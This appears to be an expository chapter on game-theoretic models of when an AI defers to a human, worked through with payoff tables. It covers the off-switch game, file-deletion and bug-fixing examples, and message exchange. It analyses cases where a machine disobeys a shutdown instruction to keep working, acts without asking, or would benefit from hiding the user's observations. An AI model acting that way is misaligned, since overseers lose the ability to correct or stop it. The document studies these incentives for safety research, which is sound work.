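How much the cost of asking matters depends on the stakes. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine chooses between going ahead and asking, and the human can't override it if it goes ahead, so only its incentives lead it to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides and applies the model to a warehouse robot. Asking costs 100, and the robot has detected that its next grasp would probably topple a stack of goods. For one type of operator, the expected loss from the grasp is 840. If that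 type of operator would take the question as a warning and stop the grasp, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the robot has such an operator exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The robot puts that chance at 50%, so asking is worthwhile despite the cost.

Freedman and Gleave don't regard every failure to ask as dangerous. A machine that skips questions about mugs may still stop when somebody tells it to, and they suggest treating deference as a matter of degree. In the off-switch game, skipping the question still counts as acting unilaterally. Whether that matters depends on what the machine does without asking, and a machine with a false belief about the stakes may skip a question it should have asked.

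Shutting down can also mean losing the value of work still to be done. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which the machine has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The machine learns that the first action is harmful, but it still doesn't know whether the second would be useful, and it has 99 rounds left to find out. So it drops the first action and stays on to propose the second. The machine disobeys because it is uncertain about the second action. If it knew that action was also harmful, it would have nothing to gain by staying on.

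Freedman and Gleave's solution is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. She can then say "wait" when another action might be worthwhile and "shut off" only when none is. If she uses the two answers correctly, the machine can infer from an instruction to shut off that staying on has no benefit, so it no longer has a reason to disobey.

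## A model in which each side knows something the other does not

In the hotel and warehouse calculations, human error or a penalty for asking could give a machine a reason to bypass the human. In Garber and colleagues' game, the human never errs and asking carries no penalty, but each side may know something that the other doesn't. Even then, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the machine to act without asking her.

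They study this case because the machines that would be hardest to switch off will probably know things their users don't, since these machines are also likely to compute faster and have more sensors than their users.

### How the game works

The partially observable off-switch game has four steps:

1. Nature picks a state, which includes everything that affects the payoff, such as the human's own preferences.
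2. Each player receives an observation that depends on the state. The two observations may be related.
3. The machine, knowing only its own observation, acts at once, waits, or switches itself off.
4. If the machine waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. She knows her own observation and the fact that the machine has waited.

The common payoff is u_a(S) if the action goes ahead in state S, and u_o(S) if it doesn't. In the examples below, u_o is always 0.

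Asking the human carries no penalty, because an action has the same payoff whether the machine takes it at once or the human allows it. The game lasts one round, the human is rational, and both players know the probabilities and the payoffs.

The machine also can't change what the human sees, because both observations arrive before anyone moves. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study a wider family of games without this restriction. They prove that an assistant sometimes has to interfere with the human's observations to get the best payoff, even when the human plays optimally.

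### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant obtains code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant can tell which it has. It can run the code at once, ask her whether to run it, or switch itself off.

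| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer simply fails to delete the files. The right code is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster.

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, saying yes has an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user refuses, which gives 0. On version 2.0, saying yes has an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

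Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so asking is worth an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall expected payoff is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4.

The two plans lead to different outcomes in only one of the four situations, when the assistant has legacy code and the computer runs version 1.0. An assistant that always asks gets a refusal here, because the user can't rule out that the code is modern and would crash her computer. Her refusal is not a mistake given what she knows, but it loses her a payoff of 3. This situation comes up a quarter of the time, which accounts for the difference of 3/4.

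### Finding the best pair of rules

Garber and colleagues judge each game by its optimal policy pairs. If the machine bypasses the human in the best pair, it isn't making an error, so training it to play better would not remove the behaviour.

The paper acknowledges that this standard is limited because the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, the user might want to decide for herself what runs on her computer, and the table gives no value to that. An optimal policy pair could then be worse for her than its payoff suggests.

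To find the best pair of rules in a small game, we can list every rule the human might follow and work out the machine's best reply to each. We can leave out rules that involve tossing a coin. Once the other player's rule is fixed, the average payoff from several moves can't exceed the payoff from the best of them, so a player can replace a random choice with a definite one at no loss.

The user sees one of two versions and gives one of two answers, so she has four possible rules. The numbers in brackets are the expected payoffs of the assistant's best replies.

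| User allows code on | Assistant's best reply with legacy code | Assistant's best reply with modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | Run it or ask (1) | Any move (0) | 0.5 |
| Version 2.0 only | Run it (1) | Ask (2.5) | 1.75 |
| Version 1.0 only | Ask (1.5) | Run it or switch off (0) | 0.75 |
| Neither version | Run it (1) | Any move (0) | 0.5 |

The best payoff is 1.75, and only one pair of rules achieves it. A single player who knew both the version and the code type would get 2 by running the code only when it was compatible.

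Tong uses a similar search in the warehouse game. A coordinator chooses which kinds of robot ask and which kinds of human step in, compares the possible combinations, and keeps the best one.

### An assistant that can't read the code

If the assistant can no longer tell legacy code from modern code, running the code is worth (3 − 1 − 5 + 5)/4 = 0.5 on average. Asking is worth 1, because the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The assistant therefore always asks, so it defers 100% of the time instead of 50%. Here ignorance does make the assistant more deferential, as intuition suggests, but the user is worse off because the expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.

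The assistant defers twice as often when it can't read the code, but its average incentive to defer, Δ, doesn't change. When it can read the code, Δ is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 for legacy code and 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 for modern code, averaging 0.5. When it can't, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By contrast, in the example of the robot and the box of old paper, a worse camera raised the average Δ without changing how often the robot deferred.

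A designer could also make the assistant always ask without hiding anything from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant separate scores for deference, usefulness and three other qualities. Waiting scores +1 for deference, while acting at once or switching off scores −1. Deference is weighted so heavily that no gain on the other scores can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that such an assistant always waits, whatever each side knows.

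In the File Deletion Game, a fairly small weight on deference would be enough to make the assistant ask about legacy code instead of running it. If deference and the ordinary payoff were the only two scores, asking would gain 2 points for deference and lose 1.5 points of payoff, so the assistant would ask whenever deference had more than 0.75 times the weight of the payoff. But unless the assistant could also tell the user which code it had, her payoff would still be only 1, the same as with an assistant that can't read the code.

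### When one side's observations are redundant

The assistant that can't read the code illustrates the result about redundant observations, which is that a machine can always wait if it has seen nothing relevant beyond what the human knows. The human doesn't need to know exactly what the machine saw. Suppose the assistant sees a blurred picture of the version number and reads it correctly nine times out of ten. The user can't tell what it read, but she knows the actual number, so she would learn nothing from the assistant's reading.

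Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine never waits.

The proof is easiest to follow when one player can work out exactly what the other has seen. Suppose the assistant knows both the version and the code type. Given any optimal policy pair in which it sometimes asks, the assistant can predict the user's answer, so it can instead run the code when she would have agreed and switch itself off when she would have refused. The outcomes are the same, so the new pair is also optimal, and in it the assistant never asks.

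If the user knows both facts instead, she can make every decision the assistant would have made, so the assistant can leave them all to her.

The argument needs another step when the assistant sees a blurred picture, because the user can't reproduce a decision that depends on a reading she hasn't seen. Garber and colleagues compare the assistant with an imaginary one that sees exactly what the user sees and can always wait without losing anything. The real assistant sees a noisier version of the same observation. Adding noise to one player's observations never raises the best payoff the two can reach, so the real assistant can't do better than the imaginary one. It can do just as well by always waiting, because an assistant that always waits doesn't use what it sees.

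The result allows other optimal pairs. An assistant that knows both facts never needs to ask, but it could ask whenever the code is compatible and switch itself off otherwise, while the user always says yes. This pair also gets the maximum payoff of 2. The assistant defers to the user half the time, even though her answers don't determine the outcome.

### Why a steady trend seems likely

Varying what each player knows in the File Deletion Game gives the following results:

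| User knows | Assistant knows | How often the assistant must ask for the best payoff | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version and code type | 0% | 2 |
| Version | Code type | 50% | 1.75 |
| Version | Nothing | 100% | 1 |
| Nothing | Code type | 0% | 0.5 |
| Version and code type | Code type | 100% | 2 |

When the user knows only the version, the assistant asks 0% of the time if it knows both facts, 50% if it knows one and 100% if it knows neither. When the assistant knows only the code type, it asks 0% of the time if the user knows neither fact, 50% if the user knows one and 100% if the user knows both.

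This pattern does not hold in every game. Garber and colleagues constructed others in which the assistant bypasses the user more when it knows less or she knows more. One might expect the opposite, because the assistant bypasses the user when it knows something she doesn't, and reducing its knowledge or adding to hers should leave it with fewer reasons to do so. But the redundancy result covers only the extremes, where one player knows everything relevant that the other knows.

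In the table, the assistant defers more both when it loses information and when the user gains it, but the payoff falls in the first case and rises in the second. In this game, a designer who wants the assistant to ask more often would therefore do better to show the user the code type than to hide it from the assistant.

### What a question tells the human

In the optimal policy pair for the File Deletion Game, the assistant asks only about modern code. A user who knows this can infer from the question that the code is modern, although she can't see that herself. Garber and colleagues describe deferring as implicit communication, which is the only kind available in their basic game because the players can't send messages.

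In this case the information doesn't change her answer. On version 1.0, she expects −1 from saying yes if she ignores what the question implies, and −5 if she takes it into account, so she refuses either way. On version 2.0, she expects 2 or 5, so she agrees either way.

Suppose the assistant instead asks only when it has legacy code and switches itself off when it has modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is legacy, so she agrees on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0, the opposite of her answers in the optimal pair. This pair of rules is worth 0.75 in the table. Neither player can do better by changing only their own rule, but both would do better if they changed their rules together.

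Tong's warehouse robot example shows what can happen when the human ignores the signal. Before each grasp, the robot can detect whether a shelf bracket is damaged, but the operator can't. She knows there is a 30% chance of damage. The grasp is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. Without further information, she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow the grasp.

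Asking was worthwhile in the earlier calculation because the operator took the question as a warning. If she treats it as routine, she still expects 49 and lets the robot continue. The robot then has no reason to lose 100 by asking a question that wouldn't change her decision, so it topples the stack.

If the robot is only 50% sure it has this type of operator, treating the question as a warning raises the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. Ignoring the warning matters only if the operator puts the chance of damage below about 34%, because above that she would stop the grasp anyway.

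Tong also considers what happens over many rounds. If the robot never asks, the operator will learn from the accidents, since 90% of grasps with a damaged bracket topple a stack or drop an item and grasps with a sound bracket never do. Alternatively, the robot can ask a first question that she will ignore, so that she understands the next one. Because the first question achieves nothing immediately, the robot needs to be slightly more confident that its operator is the type who would want to stop the grasp. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the required probability rises from about 12% to about 13%.

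### Why inspection is not enough

Listing the human's rules works for the File Deletion Game because there are only four. Each additional observation doubles the number, so a human with 20 possible observations has about a million rules, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pair of rules reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check the payoff of a proposed pair by adding up the results for each combination of observations. But nobody knows a method that quickly answers the question for every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

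The proof converts a standard hard puzzle into an off-switch game. The puzzle is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, each player sees one point at random. The action has a high payoff if a link joins the two points and a disastrous one if they are the same point. The best plan is for the machine to wait only at points in one group, and for the human to allow the action only at points in the other. For a triangle, the payoffs are 9 for linked points and −81 for identical points. The best plan then has an expected payoff of 2, which is also the largest number of the triangle's links that can run between two groups.

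This kind of difficulty was known before the off-switch game. Jacob Marschak founded team decision theory, the study of players who share a goal but have private information. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (2020) describes finding the best rules for such teams as NP-hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved an early hardness result in 1985, and *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) extends it to a general class of one-round problems with two players. Garber and colleagues add that the problem remains hard even when the machine has only three moves and the human has two.

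NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many games are easy to solve. But even in an easy game, we can't tell whether the machine should defer after one observation without knowing what it does after the others. For example, running legacy code is worth 1 on average, while asking about it is worth −0.5 if the user allows code only on version 2.0 and 1.5 if she allows it only on version 1.0. Which rule is better for her depends on what the assistant does with modern code.

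One possible shortcut is to improve one player's rule at a time until neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* lists this person-by-person approach among the main methods for team problems. In the File Deletion Game, it can stop at the pair of rules worth 0.75, in which the assistant asks about legacy code but never about modern code. Anyone who examined only that pair would be wrong about when the best assistant defers.

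Another shortcut Garber and colleagues offer is to assume that the human infers nothing from the machine's decision to ask. Her rule then depends only on her own observation, and the machine's best reply is quick to calculate. They consider this realistic because experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance think only one or two steps ahead about each other's choices. The shortcut finds the optimal pair of rules in the File Deletion Game, but in the warehouse it leads to the robot that never asks and topples the stack.

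## Removing observations can make the machine defer less

In the File Deletion Game, the assistant asked more often each time it lost information. Garber and colleagues constructed another game in which losing information makes the assistant ask less often. They also constructed one in which the assistant asks less often when the user has more information. Both of these games are small enough to solve by hand.

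### An assistant that counts bugs

A programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. Her code has few, some or many bugs, each with probability 1/3, and only her assistant can count them. The assistant can try to fix them all, but it sometimes introduces new bugs. Leaving the code alone is worth 0.

| Payoff from the fix | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
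| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

In the optimal policy pair, the assistant asks when it finds few or some bugs and starts the fix at once when it finds many. When asked, a novice says yes and an expert says no. The fix then goes ahead in all four situations where it helps and in neither of the two where it does harm, so the expected payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

When there are many bugs, the assistant doesn't ask, because an expert would turn down a fix that is worth 2 to her. She can't see how many bugs there are. If the assistant asked every time, she would expect (−4 − 1 + 2)/3 = −1 from saying yes, so she would say no.

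Now suppose the assistant's counter shows only "few" or "more than a few". After "few", asking is still worth 1 and fixing at once −1, so the assistant asks. After "more than a few", asking is worth (3 + 4)/4 = 1.75, because only novices agree. Fixing at once is worth (3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/4 = 2, so the assistant goes ahead without asking. It now defers one third of the time instead of two thirds. This meets the strict test for deferring less often, because the assistant doesn't ask in any case where it didn't ask before.

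The outcome changes only for an expert with some bugs. The assistant with the good counter asks her, she refuses, and the payoff is 0. The assistant with the poorer counter goes ahead without asking, and the payoff is -1. This case occurs one time in six, so the expected payoff falls by 1/6, to 5/3.

The user can't avoid the problem by following a different rule. Under any of her other three possible rules, the best payoff would be 4/3 with either counter. Each counter therefore has only one optimal pair, and an assistant with the poorer counter can't ask about "more than a few" bugs without lowering the expected payoff.

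### Other ways to blur the count

Garber and colleagues compare only these two counters. The same payoffs determine what an assistant should do with any other counter, so the remaining rows of this table are calculated directly from them.

| What the assistant can tell apart | Asks after | Fixes at once after | Frequency of deferring | Average Δ | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, some and many | Few, some | Many | 67% | 0.17 | 11/6 |
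| "Few or some" and many | "Few or some" | Many | 67% | 0.5 | 11/6 |
| Few and "some or many" | Few | "Some or many" | 33% | 0.17 | 5/3 |
| Some and "few or many" | Both | Neither | 100% | 0.5 | 3/2 |
| Nothing | Always | Never | 100% | 0.5 | 3/2 |

The assistant defers 67% of the time when it can tell some from many, 33% when it can't, and 100% when it can't see the count at all. The last figure follows from the result about redundant observations, because an assistant that sees nothing has no information the user lacks. Removing observations can therefore make the assistant defer less only if it can still observe something.

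A real counter is more likely to confuse neighbouring levels than to confuse few bugs with many. In this game, merging neighbouring levels either doesn't change how often the machine defers or halves it. To make the machine defer more often, a designer would have to remove the counter or use one that confuses few bugs with many but still identifies the level between them.

As in the hotel example, the average Δ never falls as the assistant loses information, because the user gives the same answers in all five rows. The average stays at 0.17 from the first row to the third, while the assistant asks half as often in the third row as in the first.

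With the full count, Δ is 1 after few bugs, 0.5 after some and −1 after many. If the assistant can't tell some from many, Δ is the average of the last two, −0.25, so it stops asking in both cases. Hiding the price band from Rob had the same effect in the hotel example, but Δ could be negative there only because Alice sometimes answered wrongly or because each question carried a penalty. Here Δ is negative because the expert answers sensibly but doesn't know the number of bugs.

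### What decides whether the assistant still asks

A novice gains from the fix whatever the counter shows, and she always agrees to it, so asking can only serve to let an expert refuse. The assistant should therefore ask first when the fix would harm an expert on average, given the count, and go ahead without asking when it would help her.

The fix is worth −4 to an expert with few bugs, −1 to one with some and 2 to one with many. If the assistant can't tell some from many, the average is 0.5, so it goes ahead with the fix. If it can't tell few from many, the average is −1, so it asks. When an assistant can't distinguish a reading that would lead it to ask from one that would lead it to act, it responds to both as it would to the one where the expert stands to gain or lose more.

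The example works for a range of numbers. If the fix leaves an expert with some bugs worse off by x instead of 1, merging "some" and "many" halves how often the machine defers for any x between 0 and 2. If x is above 2, merging them raises the frequency to 100%. If x stays at 1 but the probability of each bug level changes, merging still lowers the frequency as long as "some" is less than twice as likely as "many". The share of experts makes no difference, provided the users include both experts and novices.

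Noise can have the same effect as merging. Suppose the counter always recognises "few" bugs but confuses "some" and "many", in either direction, with probability ε. After a reading of "some", the fix is worth −(1 − ε) + 2ε = 3ε − 1 to an expert on average. The assistant asks when this value is negative, which happens when ε is below 1/3, and goes ahead when ε is above 1/3.

As ε rises from 0 to 1/3, the expected payoff falls steadily from 11/6 to 5/3, but the assistant keeps deferring 67% of the time. Just past 1/3, it starts deferring only 33% of the time, and this rate holds up to ε = 1/2, where the readings "some" and "many" no longer distinguish the two levels. A designer who tested a slightly noisy counter and saw the assistant defer as often as before could not assume that a noisier one would be just as safe.

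### Which situations the pair can act in

Garber and colleagues explain the effect through the sets of situations in which the two players can make the action go ahead. After each observation, the assistant can make the action go ahead in every situation that fits the observation, in none of them, or only in those where the user would say yes. The user can't see which observation prompted a question, so she says yes at the same skill levels after "few" as after "some".

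The players' observations therefore limit which sets they can choose. An optimal policy pair uses the available set with the highest expected payoff. The amount of waiting doesn't affect this choice, because waiting has no payoff of its own.

With the full count, the players can choose exactly the four situations where the fix helps, and to do so the assistant has to ask about few bugs and about some. With the poorer counter, this set is no longer available, because the players must treat an expert with some bugs and an expert with many bugs alike. They can include both or leave both out:

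| Situations where the fix goes ahead | Expected payoff | When the assistant has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| All novices, experts with some or many bugs | 10/6 | Few bugs |
| All novices, no experts | 9/6 | Always |

The better of these sets happens to require less waiting. If the fix lowered the payoff by 3 instead of 1 for an expert with some bugs, the first set would be worth only 8/6, and the best available set would require more waiting than before.

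An extra observation for either player can likewise make a better set available, and reaching that set may take more questions or fewer.

### A user who knows more

In the opposite case, a user wants to delete files, as in the File Deletion Game, but her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The assistant's code is equally likely to be type A, which works on versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Only the assistant can tell which type it has.

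| Payoff from running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she says yes. If it is 1, she expects (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 from running the code, so she says no. The assistant does best by asking about both types, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. One line in the appendix to Garber and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives 2/3, but the paper's diagram gives 1.

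Now suppose she can see the full version number. On version 1.1 she expects (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 and says yes. On version 1.0 she expects (1 − 5)/2 = −2 and says no. These answers suit type B, because her yes gains 3 and her no avoids a loss of 5. Both are wrong for type A, because her yes loses 2 and her no gives up a gain of 1.

The assistant therefore still asks about type B but runs type A without asking. Asking about type A would be worth (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running it at once is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. The code now runs in every situation except the one that loses 5, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The assistant now defers 50% of the time, down from 100%.

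The average incentive to defer, however, rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Δ falls from 1/3 to −1/3 for type A but rises from 2/3 to 5/3 for type B, because the user's extra knowledge makes her answers less valuable for type A code and much more valuable for type B.

Half of the gain in payoff comes from the user being able to see the full number, which would raise her payoff from 1 to 7/6 even if the assistant asked every time. The other 1/6 comes from running type A without asking her.

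In this game the user learned something the assistant didn't know. If she had learned the code type instead, she would have known everything the assistant knew, and it could have kept asking every time. A designer who gives users more information hoping to increase deference therefore needs to consider whether the machine already has that information.

### Why more information never lowers the best payoff

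Making the players' observations more informative can raise or lower deference, but Garber and colleagues show that it never lowers the best expected payoff, whatever the probabilities and payoffs in the game. They derive this from a theorem that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) proved in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* for players who share a goal.

The proof works because players with better observations can act as if they had worse ones. An assistant with the full count can treat "some" and "many" alike and get the same 5/3 as an assistant with the poorer counter. If the poorer observations contain random errors, the assistant can introduce the same errors itself by rolling dice. Every plan available with the poorer observations is also available with the better ones, so the best plan can't be worse.

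This extends the result about free information for a single decision-maker to two players with a common payoff. The common payoff is essential because, as Emmons and colleagues note, giving players with competing interests common knowledge of something can leave all of them worse off.

The theorem also restricts how noise enters the observations. Garber and colleagues allow noise that affects each player separately. They also allow a chance event to decide what kind of noise both players get, as when fog blurs both players' cameras on some days, provided the event is independent of the situation the players face. They call such noise coordinated. Players with better observations could imitate how players with noisier observations act on foggy days, or how they act on clear days. The better of these two options does at least as well as the average over both kinds of days, so better observations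 still don't hurt the players.

Other kinds of noise can pass information from one player to the other. Suppose the situation consists of two digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The action is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. The user sees one digit and the machine sees the other. In one of the best plans, the machine acts at once when its digit is 1 and asks when its digit is 2, and the user allows the action only when her digit is 1. The expected payoff is 3/4.

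Suppose instead that the user learns only whether the digits differ, and the machine learns nothing. The machine can then ask every time, the user can answer correctly every time, and the expected payoff rises to 1, even though both may seem to know less without their own digits.

Producing the new observations from the old ones requires combining the two digits, which neither player could do alone, so Garber and colleagues don't count this change as a loss of information. In the bug-fixing game and its mirror case, only one player's observations change, and the change doesn't depend on what the other player sees, so the theorem applies to both cases.

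### A user who reads nothing into the question

The user can learn something from the fact that the assistant asks a question, so these results might depend on the players using questions as a code. Garber and colleagues test this with the user from their shortcut, who infers nothing from a question. She allows the action if its average payoff, given her own observation, is positive.

Both counterexamples still hold. In the bug-fixing game, a novice expects 3 and an expert expects −1, so they give the same answers as before with either counter and don't need to know which one the assistant has. In the mirror case, the averages are −0.75 and 3 for the first digit, and −2, 0.5 and 3 for the three full version numbers. These also lead to the answers in the optimal pairs. The assistant's best replies are therefore unchanged.

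The payoff theorem only partly survives. If the user ignores the question, her answers are a fixed part of the assistant's surroundings, like the weather. The assistant is then a single decision-maker, and better observations still never lower its expected payoff. But better observations for the user can. Garber and colleagues prove this with a third game, in which the user can observe the row and the assistant observes the column, with all six situations equally likely:

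| Payoff from the action | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the user can see the exact row, she allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The assistant then asks every time, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If she can see only whether the row is 3, she allows the action in rows 1 and 2, because together they average 0.25. The assistant then asks after A and switches itself off after B, for an expected payoff of 1/2.

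Knowing the exact row therefore lowers her payoff, although the assistant consults her twice as often. A user who took the question into account would avoid this loss, because she would know that the assistant asks only after A and could say yes in row 2, getting 1/2 while still seeing the exact row. With a user who ignores it, an assistant that could choose what she sees would have a reason to hide the row, much like the assistants that interfere with human observations in the work of Emmons and colleagues.

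In the bug-fixing game, it makes no difference whether the user pays attention to the question. But in Tong's warehouse game, the robot asks about the 30% of grasps with a damaged bracket only if the operator treats the question as a warning.

Suppose we extend Tong's example by removing the damage detector. The operator can then learn nothing about the bracket from the robot's question, so she allows the grasp whether or not the robot asks. The robot stops asking, and the expected payoff falls by 96. Removing an observation has again reduced deference, this time from 30% to 0%.

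This reduction depends on the cost of asking, because a robot that could ask for free would lose nothing by doing so.

### How much the counterexamples prove

Each counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a machine with less information defers at least as often. But we can't tell from the counterexamples how many games break the rule, or whether a given product is among them. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are "natural", meaning common in the real world, and leave the question open.

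The result in the bug-fixing game requires few unusual conditions. The machine must sometimes know enough to go ahead where a sensible but less informed user would refuse, and at other times do better by asking. Losing an observation must make these cases harder for it to tell apart. Software that replaces a detailed reading with a coarse warning level could easily have this effect. In the even simpler warehouse example, the robot asks because it has noticed a danger and stops asking once it can no longer detect that danger.

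But the size and direction of the effect depend on the payoffs, which Garber and colleagues chose to make their point. Of the four ways to blur the bug count, one makes the machine defer less often, one changes nothing and two make it defer 100% of the time. These proportions don't apply outside the game, because nobody has sampled real tasks to see which kind of blurring is common. The counterexamples don't support a rule that ignorance makes machines resist shutdown any more than they support the original intuition.

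These results also describe optimal play in a single round. Garber and colleagues caution that a learning algorithm that doesn't find the best rules may behave differently. An assistant given a less informative counter might keep its old habit of asking about "more than a few" bugs. It would then defer every time, and its expected payoff would be 3/2 instead of 5/3.

Another objection is that nothing has gone wrong in these games, because the assistant acts alone only where that gives the best expected payoff, and the payoff is by definition what the user wants. Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to understand when machines have a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. They also repeat that most ways of writing down payoffs can't express some of the more complex human preferences.

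The bug-fixing game shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose the user minds when the assistant changes her code without asking, and each such change lowers her payoff by an amount c that the payoff table leaves out. With the full count, the assistant gains 1 by fixing many bugs right away instead of asking, so asking would be better for her only if c were above 1. With the poorer counter, the gain from fixing "more than a few" bugs right away is only 0.25, so asking would be better if c were above 0.25.

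A user whose c is 0.5 would therefore accept the first assistant's behaviour but not the second's. The second assistant acts alone twice as often and has a weaker reason for doing so each time. It would still act alone, because it maximises the payoff in the table, which doesn't include c.

With a score like Nayebi's, which ranks deference first, the assistant would ask every time with any of the five counters, and the expected payoff in the table would always be 3/2. Hiding the bug count completely also makes the assistant ask every time, with the same payoff. But if the designer hides only part of the count, as with the poorer counter, the assistant may ask less often than it did with the full count.

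## Counterexamples with messages between human and machine

In the games so far, the assistant could tell the user something only by asking or not asking. Garber and colleagues also study a version in which the two exchange messages first. In some of these games, the assistant defers less often when it can report more or hears less from the user, although one might expect it to defer more.

### One round of free messages

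Each player has a fixed list of possible messages. After both have made their observations, they each send one message from their list at the same time, so neither message can be a reply to the other. Sending a message does not itself change the payoffs. The machine then acts, waits or switches itself off as before, but its move can now depend on the human's message, and her answer can depend on the machine's. The earlier games are the special case in which each list has only one message, so neither player can tell the other anything.

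A longer list never lowers the best expected payoff, because the players can leave the extra messages unused.

In the File Deletion Game, a message from either player can raise the best payoff from 1.75 to 2. If the assistant can say whether its code is legacy or modern, it can ask every time, and the user will agree exactly when the code suits her computer. If only the user can send a message, she can tell the assistant her version, and it never needs to ask.

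Garber and colleagues show that this holds in every game of this kind. If the machine has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw, and there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. If the human can report everything they saw, there is an optimal pair in which the machine never waits. This is because a player's observations are redundant once the other player knows them. If both can report everything, there are optimal pairs of both kinds. A machine that can report everything can therefore always defer without reducing the payoff, however much the human tells it.

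The machine often needs fewer messages than it has observations. In the bug-fixing game, an expert only needs to know whether there are many bugs. With the two messages "many" and "not many", the assistant with the full count can ask every time and still get the best payoff of 11/6. The assistant with the poorer counter asked only a third of the time when it couldn't send messages. If it can report its reading to the user, it can ask every time and still get 5/3.

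### Taking away the human's message

With shorter lists, telling the machine less can make it defer less often. In the example Garber and colleagues use to prove this, the human sees a number from 1 to 4 and the machine sees one of five letters. All 20 combinations are equally likely, and not acting is worth 0.

| Payoff from the action | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
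| Letter X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| Letter A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Letter B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Letter C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Letter D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Suppose the machine can't send messages, but the human can send one of two, which amounts to one bit of information. In the best plan, she tells the machine whether her number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). If the machine asks, she allows the action on 1 and 3 and refuses on 2 and 4. The machine replies to her message as follows:

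| Human's message | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ask | Act at once | Ask | Switch off | Switch off |
| High | Ask | Switch off | Switch off | Act at once | Ask |

The action then goes ahead only in the eight situations where it helps, so the expected payoff is 26/20 = 1.3. The machine asks in 8 of the 20 situations, or 40% of the time.

Without the human's message, the best plan has to collect both payoffs of 10, because a plan that misses either can't get more than 16/20 = 0.8. To collect both and avoid the losses of 30 in the same row, the machine has to ask after X, and the human has to answer as before. But with those answers, asking after any other letter loses on average. After B, for example, the machine would gain 1 when her number was 1 and lose 30 when it was 3, for an average of −7.25. The average is the same after A, C and D, and acting at once is worse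 still. The machine therefore asks only after X, which comes up 20% of the time, and switches itself off after the other four letters. The expected payoff falls to 1.

The human's message made it safe for the machine to ask her. After B and "low", the machine could rule out 3 as her number, and her answer showed whether it was 1 or 2. Without the message, her yes could mean either 1 or 3, so asking would be too risky.

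The result also holds if the small gains are all equal to any other amount between 0 and 5 instead of 1.

By contrast, the average incentive to defer rises slightly when the machine loses the message, from −5.0 to −4.8, because the human's answers stay the same while the machine gets worse at deciding alone.

To get the best payoff, the machine must defer to the human at least 20% of the time when she has one possible message and at least 40% when she has two. With three, she can single out one of her numbers, and the minimum falls back to 20%. With four, she can report her number exactly, and the machine never needs to defer.

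### What the machine does when it stops asking

Without the message, the machine asks less often but doesn't resist shutdown more. With the message, it acts without asking in 20% of situations (after A and "low" or after C and "high") and switches itself off in 40%. Without the message, it never acts without asking and switches itself off in 80%. The example proves Garber and colleagues' claim that the machine asks less often, but the machine asks less because it switches itself off more often.

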